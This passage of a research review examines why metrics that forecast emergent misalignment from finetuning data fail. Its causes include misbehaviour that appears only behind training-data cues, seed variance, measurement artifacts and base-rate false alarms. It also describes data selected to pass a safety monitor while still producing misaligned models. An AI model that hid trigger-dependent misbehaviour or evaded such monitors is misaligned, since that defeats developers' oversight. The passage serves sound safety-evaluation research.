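Surprising side effects are hard to forecast with most other metrics too, because a metric can rank an outcome only after someone has thought of it. For example, researchers have to name a trait before they can compute its persona vector, and they have to identify two solutions before they can compare their efficiency.

A ranking can be correct and still leave out the most likely outcome. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of learning the general rule from some dataset, a 0.01% chance of learning the narrow one, and an almost 90% chance of learning a rule that nobody has considered. A metric that gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for the general rule over the narrow one is correct. But a developer who uses those odds to predict general misbehaviour will be wrong about 90% of the time.

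The rule that nobody considered can be an ordinary one. In the experiment with poisoned fish recipes, GPT-4o followed neither of the rules one might have compared beforehand, "be harmful everywhere" and "poison the fish dishes and do nothing else". When a fifth of the recipes were poisoned, Dubiński and colleagues found that 8.7% of its answers to a bored user on a fishing trip were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a user who asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

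Longer lists of outcomes help, but they can still miss changes that nobody thought to include. Neither the 16 failure modes in AlignmentForecastBench nor the 265 values in the study of value changes would have led anyone to look for the invented links that Bhalla and colleagues found. They searched a large set of learned features, which is the best method so far for finding such changes. A developer could also finetune a small model, find the prompts on which its output probabilities moved most, and read its answers.

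### An outcome that depends on how one measures it

Even when the outcome has a name, small choices can change the result a metric has to match. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in alternating phases on risky and safe answers to financial questions, and regularly asked it the eight standard questions. At first, the model seemed to recover almost immediately. Forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and further training on risky answers did not bring it back.

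They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with safe answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky answers could make a recovered model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues do not establish why length matters, and their evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset. Still, a metric that scores only how harmful the answers are would have given the same prediction for both versions. Future work could check whether other quick repairs, such as Wang and colleagues' repair with about 200 benign examples, also depend on length.

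Rao and colleagues also tried to reproduce a proposed warning sign. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had found that a LoRA adapter's weights changed direction sharply around the time a model became misaligned. If vₜ is the adapter's weight vector at step t, one can detect such a turn with

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ),

which is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they double back. There was a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later phases, the value went up and down repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

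The usual outcome measure, a single rate of misaligned answers, also leaves out which behaviours changed. Domingues and colleagues measure the shift in each of eight behaviours as

Δ = (rate after finetuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. Among 104 finetuned models, they found 1,317 pairs with matching rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The median of the largest difference within a pair was 0.28, four times as large as resampling the test items would produce.

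This scale probably exaggerates some of the differences. The original models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time. A rise in deception from 60% to 72% counts as a shift of 0.30, the same as a rise from zero to 30% in another behaviour. Deception showed the largest difference in 63% of the pairs that differed by more than 0.20. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

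The single rate is still a good guide to severity, since its rank correlation with the average shift across the eight behaviours was 0.84. But it can miss a change. Averaged over eight models, finetuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0% on the standard questions, while discrimination shifted by 0.18. A developer with a metric that matches the single rate perfectly could therefore estimate roughly how much will go wrong, but would learn little about which behaviours will change.

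### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

A test can also return zero because the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a cue that the test lacks. Dubiński and colleagues studied three common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. The table compares misaligned answers to the standard questions with and without a cue from the training data.

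| Training | Model | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Some interventions worked better than others. Later training on harmless data left very little misalignment even with the cue, and most of what remained came from two of the eight questions. For the teaching data, the effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

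Hidden misbehaviour can also make a correct forecast look wrong. If a metric flags the mixture with 20% insecure code as dangerous, researchers who check the forecast with the standard questions will record a false alarm. AlignmentForecastBench contains similar mixtures. If its multiple-choice questions lack the relevant cues, it may miss some failures that appear only with a trigger.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, someone who does not know the misaligned training data is unlikely to guess the cues. A forecaster who reads the data can write test prompts that copy its subject, format and typical phrases, but some cues would be hard to guess even then. In one experiment, 90 training examples gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, and an inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The finetuned models almost never called themselves Hitler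 without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt, and often with a system prompt that told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

Some training methods leave less misalignment behind. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers from its own outputs instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in DeepSeek-V3.1. These were all small supervised finetuning runs, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks on its own.

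### Different results from the same data

A metric computed from the dataset and the original model gives one forecast, but two training runs that share both can end differently. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) finetuned 100 copies of BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new sentence pairs of the same kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

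Part of the variation between runs is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this noise from real differences between runs, using 1,000 finetuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, which would fall to 0.21 with an unlimited test set, so real differences made up about 7% of the variance. For the larger model, the standard deviation would fall from 2.24 to 2.08 points, so real differences made up about 86% of the variance. The same calculation for emergent misalignment would show how much of the disagreement between Schreiber and Goldstein's paired runs was noise.

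More recent measurements confirm that the seed still matters. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation across five finetuning seeds was about 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points on three tasks from standard language benchmarks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) finds that results from LoRA runs differing only in the seed varied roughly twice as much as the usual error bars suggest. The spread can be far larger for misbehaviour that depends on a trigger. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate at which inoculated models called themselves Hitler ranged from 0% to 90% across models.

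This limits how accurate any forecast from the data can be. If a dataset makes a model misaligned in 60% of runs, a forecaster who knows the exact rate will still mispredict 40% of them. A benchmark with one run per dataset counts those cases as errors. Researchers could instead repeat each run and ask forecasters to predict the share of runs that produce a misaligned model, but few do. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes this to the cost.

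The pretraining seed may matter even more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models, which differed only in their seed, on statements about 5,175 cities. The statements included facts such as the distance between two cities, but not the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then finetuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples combined cities from both groups.

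The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on combined groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the finetuning seed affected this accuracy much less, except in models near the middle of the range. Accuracy on examples like those in training also predicted it poorly, because most models did well on those examples (the median was 89%) whether or not they could combine the groups.

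Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal representations. They trained two poor models to match a good model's activations at one layer, and the poor models' accuracy on combined groups rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to match the good model's output probabilities left their accuracy at about 7%. Two pretrained models can evidently give much the same answers and still generalise differently after the same finetuning, so a metric based only on the data and the answers cannot distinguish them.

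A metric based on the representation does better, but not by enough to be reliable. Yang and Park fitted a simple linear predictor to the models' activations before finetuning. Only 15 of the 278 models later reached 30% accuracy on combined groups, and 7 of those were in the predictor's top tenth. About one in four models in the top tenth therefore reached 30%, compared with one in 18 overall.

The problem may be smaller in large models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that when larger models are pretrained with different seeds, their output probabilities become more similar again late in pretraining, while those of smaller models never do. But the city models show that similar outputs don't guarantee similar generalisation, and nobody can pretrain a frontier model hundreds of times to check.

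Another response is to change the training so that its outcome is easier to predict. When Yang and Park limited how fast a model's representation could change during finetuning, models with a poor representation could no longer learn even the ordinary examples well. Accuracy on those examples then ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on combined groups rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The gain is modest and the task is artificial, but the predictor is accuracy on held-out examples, which every developer already measures.

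### Other models, methods and data

Researchers have tested most of these metrics on a small range of training set-ups, typically LoRA adapters trained on a single kind of data. Domingues and colleagues found that changing only the model can greatly change the result. Averaged over the same thirteen datasets, the shift towards misbehaviour was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size across the eight models. Qwen's architecture may explain its small shift. Only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention, and the adapters left the corresponding part of the other 48 unchanged. A metric calibrated on Ministral would therefore raise false alarms on Qwen.

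Narrow data may also make finetuning look easier to interpret than it usually is. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly finetuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on random web text and, at each of the first few token positions, averaged the difference in activations over many texts. When they added this average to the finetuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its finetuning data, even though the web text was unrelated to that data. An AI agent with access to these differences identified at least the broad content of the finetuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only send each model up to 50 prompts.

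Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. When every training example has the same theme, the model can lower its loss by constantly shifting its activations towards that theme. Broad finetuning on chat data left little or no trace of such a shift, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow data removed most of it. Metrics that average projections or measure drift along a few trait directions would detect a constant shift most easily, so they may do worse on the mixed datasets that companies use. However, persona vectors worked on samples of real chats, and Bhalla and colleagues made successful predictions about a broad preference dataset, which is some evidence against that worry.

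How a model learns a behaviour also affects how easily researchers can find that behaviour inside it. Researchers who study detection methods often use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. The researchers used seven training methods, including supervised finetuning and DPO, and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. They then measured how well four interpretability methods could reveal the quirk.

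The results varied widely even though the quirks were equally strong, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. One of the four detection methods, which uses a second model to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Rewriting the training data for the submarine quirk made it harder to find. The order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk on which Szablewski and colleagues tested it. They also found that mixing in unrelated data did not consistently hide a quirk, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found.

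Szablewski and colleagues measured whether one can detect a behaviour, not whether it spreads. Their results apply most directly to monitors that read activations during training. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, for example, failed on a larger model until they refitted it. The results apply less directly to metrics computed from the original model, but a correlation between such a metric and behaviour under one training method still needs checking under the method that a developer plans to use.

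### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a forecast that carries over to new models can raise mostly false alarms. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Suppose a developer applies a test to 1,000 datasets, and the test is right 70% of the time on both harmful and harmless ones.

| | 22% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful datasets | 220 | 10 |
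| Harmful datasets flagged | 154 | 7 |
| Harmless datasets flagged | 234 | 297 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 40% | 2.3% |

The first column uses the rate at which failures emerged in the benchmark. Even at that rate, always answering "no failure" would be right 78% of the time, more often than the test is. But the researchers deliberately put failures into much of the benchmark's data, and nobody knows the rate in ordinary finetuning. If that rate is closer to 1%, about 43 of every 44 alarms will be false.

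Checking more behaviours makes this worse. With 16 failure modes per dataset and a false-alarm rate of 30%, a harmless dataset produces 4.8 false alarms on average. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it measures how often a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on how rare harmful cases are.

Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms, but the test then misses more harmful datasets. Suppose 1% of datasets are harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless datasets follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.80. If a developer sets the threshold so that only 1% of harmless datasets exceed it, about 12% of alarms will be right, and the test will miss 87% of the harmful datasets. For half of the alarms to be right, a test would have to flag harmful datasets 99 times as often as harmless ones, whereas the 70% test flags them 2.3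 times as often.

### Selecting data that scores well

All these figures assume that nobody chose the data with the metric in mind. Developers who use a metric to pick or edit their data will tend to keep datasets whose harm it underestimates. In the mildest case, the forecast is too optimistic but the choice is still a good one. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.7 with harm, both follow bell curves, and a developer picks the safest-looking of 100 datasets. That dataset's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, but its harm will be only about 1.8 standard deviations below average.

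The problem is more serious if the metric has a blind spot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 datasets are harmful, 80 with a familiar kind of harm and 20 with an unfamiliar kind. The metric flags 90% of the familiar kind but only 10% of the unfamiliar kind, the same rate as for harmless data. It catches 74 of the 100 harmful datasets, and 18 of the 26 it misses have the unfamiliar kind of harm. If the developer makes new datasets in the same way as those that passed, the metric will catch only about 35% of the harmful ones, down from 74%.

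Rebalancing the two factors of a LoRA adapter can improve the sharpness score without changing the model. There is also some evidence that selecting data can defeat simple checks. Chen and colleagues selected datasets to pass a safety monitor, but models finetuned on them still became broadly misaligned.

Few experiments have tested the better metrics by using them to select data. Persona vectors still predicted correctly after one round of selection, because the real chats that Chen, Arditi and colleagues chose for their low projections did weaken the trait. Chen and colleagues used their forecast-based filter to select data repeatedly, but its benefit was unclear outside multiple-choice questions.

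Neither experiment measured whether the metric became less accurate as selection went on. Researchers could test this by selecting datasets to different degrees, finetuning on each, and comparing the forecasts with results on tests that played no part in the selection. No such study seems to exist for any of the metrics. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated safety training can overfit to the tests developers use to find failures, and the same could happen with forecasts.

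### Uses for a weak predictor

Several of these limits come from how researchers have tested the metrics, and better experiments could remove them. Repeated runs would help show whether a prediction missed because the metric was wrong or because of chance, and tests with cues from the training data would uncover some of the failures that current tests miss. Matching the length of harmful and harmless answers takes almost no effort. Running more seeds takes a lot of compute, as Domingues and colleagues point out about their 104 models, but a study could cover fewer combinations and repeat each one. Better experiments still won't make rare failures common or identify outcomes that nobody has imagined.

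A predictor that raises mostly false alarms can still save work. Suppose a company finetunes 1,000 models, 10 of them harmful, and can thoroughly audit only 304. If it chooses them at random, it will find about 3 of the harmful models. If it audits the 304 that the 70% test flags, it will find 7. The risk among the other 696 falls from 1% to 0.4%, which doesn't justify releasing them without further tests.

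A weak predictor is even more useful for choosing between datasets that serve the same purpose. If one of two datasets is harmful, a metric with an AUROC of 0.80 will identify the safer one about 80% of the time, no matter how rare harmful datasets are. A wrong choice does little harm if the developer would otherwise have picked at random and audits the finished model anyway. Some audits should cover randomly chosen models that the metric did not flag, because otherwise nobody will learn which failures it misses.
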